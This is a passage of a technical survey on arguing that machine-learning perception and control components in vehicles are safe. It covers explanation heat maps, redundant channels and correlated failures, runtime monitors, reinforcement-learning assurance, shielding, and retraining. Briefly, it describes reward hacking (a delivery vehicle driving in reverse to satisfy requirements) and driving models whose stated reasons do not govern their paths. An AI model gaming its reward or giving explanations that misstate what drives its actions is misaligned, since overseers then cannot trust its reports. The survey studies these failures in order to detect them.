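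This average is misleading when detections differ in strength. Suppose that, for each of two pedestrians, the detector's response during the blacking-out averages half its starting value. If the responses started at 0.8 and 0.2, the averages are 0.4 and 0.1, so the weaker detection's map seems four times as good. Florez-Zela found correlations of 0.70 and 0.82 between the strength of a detection and its deletion score. Among detections of similar, middling strength, the maps were still less faithful on PIE, by 0.034 to 0.048 against an overall average of 0.112. The detector and the method were the same for both data sets, so a check on one set of roads does not carry over to another. Florez-Zela recommends repeating the check for each operating domain before using heat maps in a safety case.

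The test has other limits. A pedestrian covered in black patches looks unlike anything in the training data, so the response may fall because the image is strange. D-RISE also covered only a crop about three times as wide and as high as the pedestrian's box, so its maps provide no evidence about the third premise if the detector relies on something outside that crop.

The fifth premise is the hardest to satisfy with heat maps. Florez-Zela sampled 6,000 labelled pedestrians from each of the PIE and JAAD data sets. Even with a confidence threshold of 0.001, the detector gave no matching box for 1,614 of them in PIE and 1,253 in JAAD. D-RISE can only explain a detection, so the audit left out all these missed pedestrians, who matter most for safety. Counterfactuals can help, because the makers can look for the smallest change that would make the detector find a missed person.

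For the fourth premise, suppose the makers photograph 200 people twice, once with a jacket and once without. The detector finds 196 of them with jackets but only 150 without, and that difference reveals the fault with no need for heat maps. All 346 heat maps could still be brightest over the chest, because a heat map shows which part of the image affected the detection, not whether the detector used the colour, texture or shape there.

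Even if all five premises hold, knowing that a detector relies on the pedestrian does not establish how often it fails. It may use the right features and still miss one person in ten in fog. Explanations therefore fit best in the AMLAS argument at an assurance claim point, on the link between the test results and the safety requirement, where they can give a reason to expect good results to extend to people who were not in the test set.

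### Stated reasons of driving models

Some newer driving models generate a short text before they plan a path. Yu and colleagues list commentary on the driving scene among the functions of one such model, SimLingo. This text is attractive as evidence because anyone can read it, but the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that in some designs the path does not explicitly depend on the text.

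In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four models by editing their reasons, for example from "nudge right" to "nudge left", while leaving the camera images unchanged. They measured how far the planned path moved, subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase, and compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras.

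In AutoVLA and ORION, changing the meaning of the text moved the path only about 3% as far as blanking the cameras did. Deleting the text or replacing it with filler moved the path about 16% as far, so the presence of text mattered more than its meaning. In Alpamayo-1.5, changing the meaning had a larger effect, moving the path 14% to 19% as far. A small effect can be good for safety, since a car should not swerve because of a false sentence when its cameras show the road correctly. But it also means that an investigator cannot treat the sentence as the cause of the manoeuvre.

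The team also checked whether each path ended on the side stated in the text. AutoVLA's did in 187 of 202 scenes from one data set. Alpamayo-1.5's did in 71 of 155, slightly worse than chance. The measure may partly explain this, because a car that nudges right on a road bending left can still end up to the left of where it started.

These results support different claims. AutoVLA's text could help a remote operator anticipate a turn, even though its meaning has little effect on the path. Alpamayo-1.5's text influences the path more, but an operator who relied on the stated direction would often be wrong. In either case, the operator also needs enough time to take over.

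In a further experiment, Manalu and colleagues erased the object that a model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck, and ran the model again. Encouragingly, the new text never treated the erased object as present. But the path did not always change to match the text. In one scene, the text changed from nudging right to nudging left, while the path stayed about the same.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao et al., 2026) tested 13 models on which objects in a scene affect the vehicle and what would happen if those objects changed. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, while four scored below the roughly 46% expected from random guessing on the mix of two-option and four-option questions. The models that answered better did not plan more accurate paths, although a comparison of so few models could miss a moderate link.

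Training can make a model's explanations more consistent. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) rewarded a driving model when its scene description, justification and path were consistent with the image and with one another. Its consistency score rose by 4% over the best existing training for this purpose, and it responded 1.6 times as well to rare scenes in which the team had added or removed an object. Foutter and colleagues caution that the model may still compute its path without using the text, even when the text is consistent. Consistency is therefore only a weak reason to accept an explanation, though inconsistency is a good reason to reject it.

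### Finding faults and showing their absence

Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts on explainable AI and certification. Several had found errors in models by using explanations, but the group expected explanations to provide little assurance of safety.

A wrong explanation is more dangerous when it is used as evidence that a fault is absent than when it is used to look for faults. If a heat map suggests that the detector relies on jackets, the shuttle's makers can test it on photographs of people without jackets, and they lose only an afternoon if the map was misleading. If the maps look fine and the makers cite them as evidence that the detector has no such fault, they may never run that test and so may miss the fault.

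Suppose one detector in five relies on a shortcut such as the jackets. Heat maps reveal the shortcut in 60% of those detectors and wrongly suggest one in 10% of sound detectors. If a detector's maps look clean, the chance that it still has a shortcut is:

(0.2 × 0.4) ÷ (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 10%

Clean maps halve the estimated probability of a serious fault but still leave it at 10%. Suspicious maps raise it to 60%, which is ample reason for another test.

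The makers would have to justify the 60% to use clean maps as evidence. They could train some detectors with deliberate shortcuts, mix them with sound ones, and count how many of the flawed detectors the reviewers identify from the maps alone. The result would probably overstate how often reviewers catch natural shortcuts, which may be harder to spot than planted ones.

Two of the experts also warned that certifiers check whether evidence meets a standard but have no process for checking whether it is correct. Different explanation methods often disagree about the same decision, so a developer could try several and submit the most reassuring maps. An assessor can guard against this by asking the developer to specify in the verification plan which method and images it will use, and to keep every map in the log.

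## Do several different models, or a simple monitor, make the argument stronger?

Tests, proofs and explanations all leave some doubt about a single learned component, and a common response is to add a second one. Suppose the airport shuttle has two channels, each a complete path from sensor to braking command, and it stops if either reports a person. If the channels fail independently, their failure rates multiply, as with the robot's camera and bumper switch. Two channels that each miss one person in 1,000 would then both miss the same person once in a million encounters.

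Testing the channels separately also takes far fewer encounters, if their misses are independent. By the 3/p rule, each channel needs only about 3,000 encounters without a failure, instead of about 3 million for the two together.

### Why separate channels fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, studied programs that separate teams write to the same specification. For each input x, they define θ(x) as the share of all the programs such teams might write that would fail on x. Even if the teams never communicate, the chance that two randomly chosen programs both fail on a random input is:

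chance that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term alone would be the result if failures were independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that occurs in use is equally hard.

Suppose each of the shuttle's channels fails on one input in 1,000, but all the failures occur on the hardest 1% of inputs, such as people in dark clothes at dusk. On those inputs, each channel fails one time in ten. Both then fail on 1% × 1/10 × 1/10 of inputs, or 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent. If one channel misses somebody, the input must be hard, so the other channel has a one-in-ten chance of missing them too. The second channel therefore makes a miss ten times rarer, and a safety case that relied on a factor of a thousand would be wrong.

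### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately from one specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests.

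More than one program failed on 1,255 tests, ten times the roughly 126 that the individual failure rates would predict if failures were independent. Eight programs failed at once on two tests.

Some of the students had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. This error made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed every test that the second failed.

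Knight and Leveson caution that they studied one small problem and that their result does not make multiple versions useless. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report that groups of three programs from Knight and Leveson's experiment, with a majority vote, were on average ten times as reliable as single programs. Some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so an average gain is weak evidence for the particular system in a safety case.

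### Forcing the channels to differ

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, offered a partial way out. If the teams have to use different methods, A and B, inputs that are hard for one may be easy for the other:

chance that both fail = (average of θ for A) × (average of θ for B) + covariance of the two

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It can also be negative, in which case the two methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

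Suppose one of the shuttle's channels uses a camera, and its hard 1% of inputs occur at dusk. The other uses a laser scanner, and its hard 1% occur in heavy spray. If the two sets of inputs never overlap, the channels never fail together. If a tenth of each set belongs to both, because there is sometimes heavy spray at dusk, both channels fail on 1 input in 100,000. That is a tenth of the earlier pair's rate, but ten times the rate if the channels failed independently. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming, in a real project, that channels will fail together less often than independent ones would (a negative covariance). They conclude that developers have to measure the dependence.

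### Several neural networks

N-version machine learning applies the same idea to trained models. Developers can vary the training data, the network architecture or the sensor, and then combine the outputs by a vote. Varying the data helps only if the datasets have different gaps. Datasets from two different cities, for example, may both contain hardly anyone on crutches.

*Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) combined three architectures and gave more weight to models whose mistakes were less dangerous. Misreading a speed limit of 20 as 70 counts as more dangerous than mistaking a school crossing for a cycle crossing. The weighted vote reduced severe errors, and the combination withstood deliberately altered images better than single models. A plain majority vote gives no answer when all three models disagree, so the safety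 case must specify what the car does then.

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measured how far the errors of different detectors overlap. They ran up to five detectors with different architectures on 2,000 images from a driving simulator, counting both missed objects and false reports as errors. For the vote in this table, a box counts if at least half of the detectors report it:

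| Detectors | Errors that all of them share | Mean average precision after the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 0.522 |
| 2 | 9.6% | 0.580 |
| 3 | 6.8% | 0.560 |
| 4 | 5.0% | 0.609 |
| 5 | 4.4% | 0.559 |

Each detector is wrong on roughly a fifth of objects. If five such detectors failed independently, they would all be wrong on about 0.03% of objects, less than a hundredth of the measured share.

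How often two detectors make the same errors also depends on which detectors are paired. Among all 21 pairs from a larger pool of seven, the best pair shared errors on 7.1% of objects, and two versions of YOLO shared errors on 14.5%. If errors were independent, both figures would be below 4%. The figures probably understate the overlap for missed objects, because they include false detections, and two detectors seldom produce the same false detection.

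The middle column is also a best case, since it assumes that the system always relies on the right detector. The voted score is more realistic, and it is barely higher than the best single detector's score of 0.588. Adding a fifth detector lowered the voted score.

A team that multiplies error rates can therefore badly underestimate how often the combined system fails. Bloomfield and colleagues give a sample claim that two cameras, each of which finds 85% of vehicles, together miss only 2%. Their evidence for this includes an analysis showing that the failures are independent. Without that analysis, the team knows only that the two cameras together miss no more than 15%.

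### Mobileye's two channels

Mobileye, a developer of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, makes the best-known claim of this kind. It has built one car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on only radar and lidar (laser scanning), and it combines the two subsystems in its product. The company argues that the probability of both subsystems missing a critical object "is the product" of their individual probabilities of missing it. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, tens of thousands of hours of data are then enough to validate each subsystem, whereas a system that fuses its sensors early needs hundreds of millions of hours.

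The 3/p rule reproduces these figures. A team can show that a channel fails less than once in 10,000 hours by testing it for 30,000 hours without a failure. If two such channels are independent, both fail in the same hour less than once in 100 million hours. Showing this by testing the pair together would take 300 million hours without a joint failure.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) states the argument mathematically, which makes the assumption easier to see. If three subsystems decide by majority vote and each makes a dangerous error with probability at most p, the vote is wrong with probability at most 3cp². Here c is an upper limit on how many times as often two subsystems fail together as they would if their errors were independent.

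The size of the saving depends on c. In the shuttle example with dark clothes, c was 100. For channels that fail once in 10,000 hours, it could be as high as 10,000, which would mean they always fail together. A team would need to drive 30 million hours without a joint failure to show that c is at most 10 for one pair, so most of the saving disappears. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, likewise concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for conventional software at very high levels of reliability.

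The argument for a low c therefore has to come from physics and design. These offer some support, because darkness blinds a camera but not a lidar, and the 2017 paper states that some pairs of sensors have completely uncorrelated errors. However, Littlewood and colleagues warn that using different sensors does not make design faults in the processing independent. Both subsystems may have learned from recordings of the same streets, with the same rare objects missing. Mud can also cover all the sensors at once, and a parked van may hide a child from both channels.

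In Mobileye's *AV safety demands True Redundancy*, chief executive Amnon Shashua compares the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asks how likely both are to crash at once. The two phones rarely crash together, but both can lose their signal in the same tunnel. The safety case needs a list of conditions in which cameras and lidar could both fail, with tests of both channels in each. Mobileye's design helps because each channel builds its own full picture of the road, so the company can log every disagreement. An object that both channels miss will not appear in that log, so engineers also need an independent record of what was there.

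Disagreements between channels can also make the car stop needlessly. If the car brakes whenever either channel reports an obstacle, it brakes for the false alarms of both. *The Safety Shell* (2023) describes a design in which many harmless differences between perception systems can trigger the fallback and stop the vehicle. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), BMW's Personal Pilot L3 switches to a safe fallback path only when the car violates two or more safety constraints, each calculated from a different sensor channel. This reduces needless stops, but a danger that only one channel detects will not trigger the switch.

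The same paper points out that under ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics, developers can lower the integrity level of redundant channels only if each channel meets the original safety requirement by itself.

### A learned component with a simple monitor

Zhao and colleagues consider how to divide a reliability target between two channels an open problem, because a hard input is likely to make both fail. They mention one option, which is to make the second channel simple enough to verify formally. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) uses several AI perception models, which vote, and a simpler path without AI as the backup.

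A runtime monitor can be even simpler because it does not have to recognise what it detects. The shuttle's monitor could be a laser scanner with a short conventional program that brakes hard whenever anything solid is in the path within 12 metres. If it responds in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the shuttle stops from its top speed of 36 kilometres an hour in exactly 12 metres.

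Bloomfield and colleagues provide an argument template for such designs. It makes one claim about the learned sensor, one about the "guards" that detect trouble and one about the recovery action. A side claim, which needs most of the reasoning, has to justify that the three together keep the system safe. The template has three kinds of guard:

| Guard | Example for the shuttle | What it can miss |
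|---|---|---|
| Environment: are conditions suitable for the component? | A light meter detects that it is too dark for the camera | An unusual person in good light |
| Health: is the component under strain? | Small changes to the image change the detector's answer | A detector that is steadily wrong |
| Behaviour: do inputs and outputs stay within limits? | The scanner finds an object too close for the shuttle's speed | A person lying below the laser beam |

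Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of the guards, so that engineers can verify them by conventional means and the case relies less on the neural network. The team first has to establish whether it can define limits that are safe and still let the vehicle do its job. A guard that checks only the detector's output would not be enough for the shuttle, because an empty road is a normal output and the guard would not flag a missed person.

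### What the team must show about the monitor

A laser scanner strengthens the argument if it finds people the detector misses. Suppose the detector misses one person in 1,000. The scanner finds 99% of all people but only 70% of those the detector misses, because dark clothes that hide a person from the detector can also reflect little laser light. Both then miss the same 3 people in 10,000, thirty times as many as if the scanner found 99% of the people the detector misses. The team should therefore test the scanner on people the detector has missed.

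Engineers would need 59 such people to claim that the monitor misses fewer than one in twenty, and collecting them would take about 59,000 encounters in normal use. Testing the model and monitor together for the same joint failure rate would take no more encounters than that. The monitor's advantage is that engineers can also analyse it. They can calculate the smallest object its beams will hit at 12 metres and prove that the program always brakes when it should.

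Bloomfield and colleagues list shared causes of failure among the defeaters for this architecture. Giving the guard different input data and a separate computer provides some defence against them. Where dependence remains, the team should justify its estimate of that dependence and allow for it in its calculation.

**The monitor does not cause too much harm itself.** At ten scans a second, a monitor that reports a phantom object in one scan out of 10,000 would stop the shuttle about every 17 minutes, and each stop could throw standing passengers to the floor. Requiring two scans in a row would remove most of these false alarms, but the shuttle would travel another metre before braking, so the trigger distance would have to grow to 13 metres. A filter on the detector's output can instead cause harm by rejecting real objects, as SMIRK's out-of-distribution detector did with real pedestrians.

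**The response is safe and comes in time.** The recovery action might be to change course, slow down, stop temporarily or end the journey. Bloomfield and colleagues implement it in conventional software, but the team must still show that it suits the situation. For example, the shuttle should brake hard for a person ahead, but not for a plastic bag when a bus is close behind. The 12 metres also depend on a road surface that allows the full braking rate. If ice halves that rate, the shuttle needs 22 metres, so the monitor would have to trigger earlier or the shuttle would have to drive more slowly in freezing weather.

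Monitors work best for hazards with a simple physical description, such as a solid object in the path. A scanner cannot detect whether a junction has a stop sign. For traffic lights, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that the car use a map and limit its speed if it detects no light where the map shows one. The same check would work for permanent stop signs, but a temporary sign at roadworks would not be on the map, so the car would depend on its detector alone.

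## Can a controller trained by reinforcement learning be argued safe?

A detector identifies what is around the vehicle, and other software does the driving. Developers can train that software too, often by reinforcement learning. In this method, a program called the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that picks an action in each state, to increase the total reward over time. Because the agent learns by trial and error, developers usually train it in a simulator.

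Reinforcement learning removes much of what the safety argument has relied on so far. A reviewer has no labelled data set to inspect. Harm often comes from a sequence of actions that each look reasonable alone. The controller's actions also affect which situations it encounters next, so a new controller encounters different situations even on the same site. Training optimises for the reward, which may not match the safety requirement.

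### How AMLAS-RL changes the six stages

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos et al., 2025) sets out AMLAS-RL, a version of AMLAS for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. The scoping stage is unchanged. The requirements stage may involve little translation, because a controller that drives the whole vehicle can use the vehicle's requirements unaltered. The team marks any requirement that conflicts with the controller's goal, because the reward will have to balance the two. For example, avoiding dangerous areas may conflict with taking the shortest route.

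The data stage changes most. It produces three plans instead of three data sets. The training plan covers the simulator, how practice runs start and end, and how the team tracks progress. The internal test plan sets out how the developers will evaluate candidate controllers. An independent team writes the verification plan, which the developers don't see. The four properties of good data apply to whatever generates the agent's experience. The simulator must reproduce real dynamics (accuracy), supply realistic sensor readings (relevance) and cover the operating environment (completeness). The training plan must make the agent explore and revisit states where appropriate (balance).

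The developers design the reward at the learning stage and record it in the development log. Verification then uses measures of behaviour other than the reward, and the log of errors at deployment records whole sequences of states. The reward influences where the agent explores, so a choice the developers make at the learning stage can undermine the coverage they argued for at the data stage. Imrie and colleagues leave this difficulty for future work.

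### A delivery vehicle in a simulator

Their example is a small delivery vehicle that must reach a goal in an area with one obstacle and eight unsafe zones, all placed at random. The zones represent something like radiation that could damage the cargo. The controller receives 48 range readings and sets the speeds of the left and right wheels. The battery lasts 250 time steps. There are three requirements:

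- **SR1:** the vehicle reaches the goal before its battery runs out in at least 60% of missions.
- **SR2:** it spends no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones.
- **SR3:** it hits the obstacle in at most 10% of missions.

The developers tested the trained controller on 1,000 random missions. The verification team ran another 500, plus 250 that started 20 to 30 centimetres from the obstacle. The team also used 5,000 missions to build a Markov model, which gives the probability of moving from one simplified state to the next. Each state records the remaining energy, the distances to the obstacle and unsafe zones, and whether the vehicle is travelling, in a zone, crashed or at the goal. The team then used PRISM to calculate the outcomes from this model.

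| | Internal test | Verification, random starts | Verification, near obstacle | Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hit the obstacle | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues concluded that the controller met all three requirements on random missions but failed SR1 and SR2 near the obstacle. They advised returning to the data stage to reconsider the plans. The example ends with that advice and does not include a second controller.

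### What the results support

Going back was the right decision, but the success rate is a weak reason for it. If the true rate near the obstacle were 60%, a test of 250 missions would give 57.6% or less about one time in four. The random missions do not establish that the controller meets SR1 either. For 602 successes in 1,000, the one-sided 95% lower bound is:

0.602 − 1.645 × √(0.602 × 0.398 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 57.7%

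The developers would have needed about 626 successes to show a 60% success rate with this confidence. If the true rate is 60.2%, they would need around 160,000 missions to show this, so training a better controller would make more sense.

The collision results are stronger. The 7.56% figure cannot come from 1,000 missions, since that would mean 75.6 collisions. However, the verification team recorded 27 collisions in 500 missions, which gives an upper bound of about 7% on the collision rate. Near the obstacle, the upper bound is slightly above the 10% limit.

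SR2 limits every mission to 20 steps, but the team compared that limit with an average, which can be below 20 even if many missions take more than 20 steps. An average above 20 proves that at least one mission broke the limit, so the average of 23.48 steps near the obstacle is the sound reason for going back. The team should report the share of missions that exceed 20 steps.

The Markov model adds little to a direct count of successful missions. Every mission starts with the same energy and loses one unit per step, so the model can never return to an earlier state. If the model records energy exactly, multiplying its probabilities together gives the share of the 5,000 missions that reached the goal. The model is more useful for estimating probabilities for which few missions provide direct evidence, such as the chance of a collision when the vehicle is near the obstacle with little energy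 left. The accuracy of those estimates depends on whether the simplified state omits something important, such as the vehicle's heading.

The printed properties also swap two labels. The paper defines outcome 2 as a collision and outcome 3 as reaching the goal, but the properties for PRISM require outcome 2 in at least 60% of missions and outcome 3 in at most 10%. The results fit the properties with the labels switched back, so this is probably a printing error.

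### When the reward does not match the requirement

The printed reward has a similar mistake. It subtracts a cost from the vehicle's progress towards the goal, but the cost is already negative (−0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and −10 for a collision), so a collision would add 10 to the reward. Collisions rose much more slowly than successes during training, which suggests that the sign was correct in the software.

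Even with the right sign, the reward does not capture SR2, because it penalizes the twenty-first step in an unsafe zone no more than the first. Suppose one controller spends 16 steps in unsafe zones on every mission, while another spends none on four missions out of five and 80 on the fifth. Both average 16 unsafe steps and a loss of 1.6 points per mission, but only the second breaks SR2, on one mission in five.

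This mismatch is an undercutting defeater for any argument that treats a high reward as evidence of safety. Direct testing of the requirements addresses it, but only for written requirements. In reward hacking, a policy earns a high reward through unwanted behaviour. Imrie and colleagues suggest that their vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse, which could meet all three requirements and still endanger the cargo. They therefore recommend verification scenarios that could expose reward hacking.

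### Safety cases for existing controllers

Sivakumar's *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) presents a safety case for a controller that other researchers had already finished. The controller drives a Quanser QCar, a model car, through a four-way junction without traffic lights while up to three other cars cross. Because development was over, Sivakumar used only the scoping, requirements and deployment stages of AMLAS. But an independent team can still verify a finished controller, and omitting the verification stage removes an important check.

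The safety case requires the car to avoid collisions at least 96% of the time, and to do at least 2% better than a rival controller. The finished controller had scored 96.2% in simulation, against 94% to 95% for the rival, so the requirement appears to have been based on the result. The simulation counted deadlocks as failures, and only 0.3% of crossings ended in a collision, so the 4% allowance for collisions is more than ten times the controller's simulated collision rate.

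The argument uses four demonstration scenarios as evidence, and all the cars crossed safely in each. Even if these were a random sample, four successes in four attempts would show only that the success rate is above about 47%.

The AI Clinician, the sepsis adviser, learned from hospital records, without experimenting on patients. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes how it divides the records of 17,083 patients into four-hour blocks, assigns each block to one of 750 states and suggests doses. The reward originally depended only on whether the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care, but the developers changed it to reflect safety requirements.

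Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, used expert opinion and the medical literature to define four hazardous decisions, including giving little or no treatment to a patient with very low blood pressure. They retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points for each such decision, a figure they found by trial and error.

Across 984,269 decision points, clinicians made 21,489 hazardous decisions. The original system recommended 20,079 and the retrained one 18,929, or 1.9% of all decision points. This percentage is low partly because the patient's condition made any of the four errors possible at no more than about 158,000 decision points. The retrained system still recommended a hazardous decision at about 12% of those points.

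A penalty discourages a decision without ruling it out. Software could block all four decisions, since they are simple combinations of doses and measurements. But Festor and colleagues point out that doctors sometimes have good reasons for them, such as raising blood pressure after certain brain haemorrhages. A warning might therefore be safer than a block.

The study also cannot show that patients would do better. Festor and colleagues estimated the retrained policy's value at 90, compared with 99.5 for the original and about 0 for the clinicians. These estimates come from records of treatments that clinicians chose, and the team did not assess the outcomes of the decisions it labelled safe or unsafe. The project also did not cover data management or deployment testing.

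### Shielding: blocking unsafe actions

For vehicles, blocking an action is often more practical. A shield is a filter that allows only approved actions in each state. As *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it, the shield intervenes only when necessary:

if the policy's action is in the allowed set, take it; otherwise, take another action from the set

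The safety claim then depends mainly on the allowed set, which can be much easier to analyse than the policy. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), a simulated car learned to drive around a block. The shield received a signal whenever a wall was less than 60 pixels away. In each step, the car moved 3 pixels and could turn up to 7.5 degrees, so it needed about 23 pixels to turn from facing a wall to driving parallel to it, less than half the distance available. The shielded car never crashed, even during training, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end.

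*Learning When to Act* (2026) uses a conventional backup controller instead of a set of allowed actions. The software predicts a safety-critical quantity one step ahead, and the backup takes over if the prediction crosses a threshold. The threshold leaves the backup enough control to recover, and the learned policy only has to perform well within that limit. The supporting proof uses a linear approximation of the system, so a safety case would have to show that the approximation is good enough up to the threshold.

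A safety case for a shield that allows some risk has to limit the risk of the whole mission, not just of each action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes the risk of each action from a model and uses thresholds such as 0.001 in its experiments. If the delivery vehicle took an independent risk of 0.001 at each of its 250 steps, its chance of an accident during the mission would be 1 − 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 22%. Developers who estimate the shield's model from data, as in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding*, also need evidence that the estimates are reliable.

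Imrie and colleagues suggest adding a shield if their vehicle fails at deployment. A shield against collisions would support SR3, but it could make SR1 harder to meet if the vehicle kept stopping near the obstacle. It could also lead the vehicle into states that were rare in training, so the team would have to repeat the tests with the shield in place.

### Evidence from real hardware

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes flight tests of an override on an F-16 fighter jet. The override kept the aircraft within limits on acceleration, altitude and location while changing the pilot's commands as little as possible. The design also accepts commands from an AI operator, but these tests used a human pilot. The flights only partly support using the override with a learned policy, because such a policy might issue commands that no pilot would, such as rapid reversals.

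*LeLaR* (2025) describes a learned controller that was trained entirely in simulation and then used to point a small satellite, InnoCube, in orbit. It performed robustly in repeated manoeuvres, and the paper compares it with the satellite's conventional controller. The result is good evidence that the simulator was realistic enough for the task, but a limited number of successful manoeuvres cannot support a claim that failures are very rare.

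In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues describe safety cases for reinforcement learning as hard to build and demonstrate the SAFE-RL framework on three small-drone applications. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) is by a group that includes US Air Force Research Laboratory engineers working to move learned controllers from simulation to flight tests.

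### Controllers that keep learning

AMLAS-RL verifies a policy that has finished training. *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) outlines a GSN argument for a system that continues to learn in use. The argument has four claims: the system's current configuration is safe, it can change to a new one safely, it can move safely to a fail-safe state if it cannot make that change, and the fail-safe state is itself safe. Bragg and Habli leave the evidence for these claims to later work. They also warn that strict limits on learning could prevent the system from discovering safer behaviour, and suggest letting it make mistakes in simulation.

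The claim about safe changes is especially hard to support. Thousands of simulated missions were not enough to show that one fixed policy for the delivery vehicle met its 60% target. A vehicle that changed its policy after each trip would need new evidence before its next trip, unless a fixed shield could keep it safe under any policy.

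## What happens to the argument when the model is retrained?

Most developers avoid letting a model learn in service. They release it with fixed weights and later replace it with a retrained version, whose safety case then has to change too. Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues (2024) complain in *I came, I saw, I certified* that ISO 26262 expects a safety case to reflect the impact of every system change, but that updating one by hand burdens teams that release often. Even a preliminary safety case for surveillance on airport surfaces ran to 200 pages.

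Retraining a network may change its answer on any image, because the network uses the same weights for all of them. When a programmer corrects one branch of a conventional program, engineers can often work out which inputs reach that branch.

An overall score can hide these changes. Suppose the airport shuttle's old detector missed 100 people in 10,000 verification images and the retrained one misses 60. The new detector may have found 65 of those 100 people and missed 25 whom the old one detected. If most of the 25 use wheelchairs, the update has made the shuttle more dangerous for wheelchair users. The team should list the newly missed people separately.

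### A change-impact analysis for one update

Suppose the shuttle's makers retrain the detector because it relied on high-visibility jackets to recognize people. They add 5,000 pictures of people without jackets and change nothing else. A change-impact analysis starts by listing what changed, in this case the training data and the weights. The team then traces the links in the argument to find every claim that depends on those items, and decides whether to keep each claim, recheck it or rebuild its evidence.

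| Claim | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The shuttle must stop if a person is on the crossing | Keep | The route and its users are the same |
| The detector must report a person at 25 metres within 0.3 seconds | Keep | The speed and brakes are the same |
| The hazard list is adequate | Recheck | The new detector may make the shuttle stop in new places |
| The training data are accurate and balanced | Recheck | The new pictures may have wrong labels or upset the balance |
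| The verification data are independent | Recheck | The developers may have trained on the pictures that exposed the fault |
| The controller responds correctly to detections | Recheck | Its code is the same, but detections may flicker differently |
| The detector meets its limits on misses and false alarms | Rebuild | The old results describe different weights |
| The simulator reproduces the detector's failures | Rebuild | The failures are different |
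| The laser scanner finds 70% of the people the detector misses | Rebuild | The detector now misses different people |

Hazards and requirements often remain valid after retraining because they describe the vehicle and its surroundings, but test results seldom do. Retraining can also change the scanner's value as a backup, because that value depends on which people the detector misses. The scanner's entry is easy to overlook because the scanner itself has not changed.

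The template for change by Bloomfield and colleagues requires claims that the agreed changes are adequate, that the team implements and deploys them correctly, and that the infrastructure for making changes is adequate. For the shuttle, this means showing that retraining removes the detector's reliance on jackets, that every shuttle runs the version the team tested, and that an interrupted download cannot leave a shuttle without a working detector.

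### Do the old version's miles count?

The 3/p rule assumes a single version, so under that rule alone the old detector's record doesn't count toward the new one. Ignoring that record seems wasteful if the new version is better. Regulators already accept informal arguments of this kind. French railway law, for example, requires a change to leave safety "at least equivalent" to what it was before.

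Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, put such arguments into mathematical form. Suppose the old system fails on a known share p of demands, and the assessor has confidence c that the new one is no worse. With no other information, the highest expected failure rate for the new system is:

worst expected failure rate = 1 − (1 − p) × c

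If the old system fails once in 10,000 demands and the assessor is 99% confident that the new one is no worse, the new system's estimated probability of failure per demand is 0.0101, about a hundred times the old rate. The estimate is this high because the calculation assumes that the new system fails on every demand if the assessor is wrong.

A few fresh tests remove most of this pessimism. Under the same assumptions, the worst expected rate falls to about 0.00014 after 100 demands without a failure and to 0.000104 after 1,000. More tests can never bring it below 0.0001, because the assessor has claimed only that the new system is no worse than the old one.

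Nearly all the benefit therefore comes from the 99%. For conventional software, engineers might justify that figure by showing that they corrected a fault without adding another. The shuttle's makers cannot show this by inspecting the weights. They could compare both detectors on representative images, but they would learn little about rare failures.

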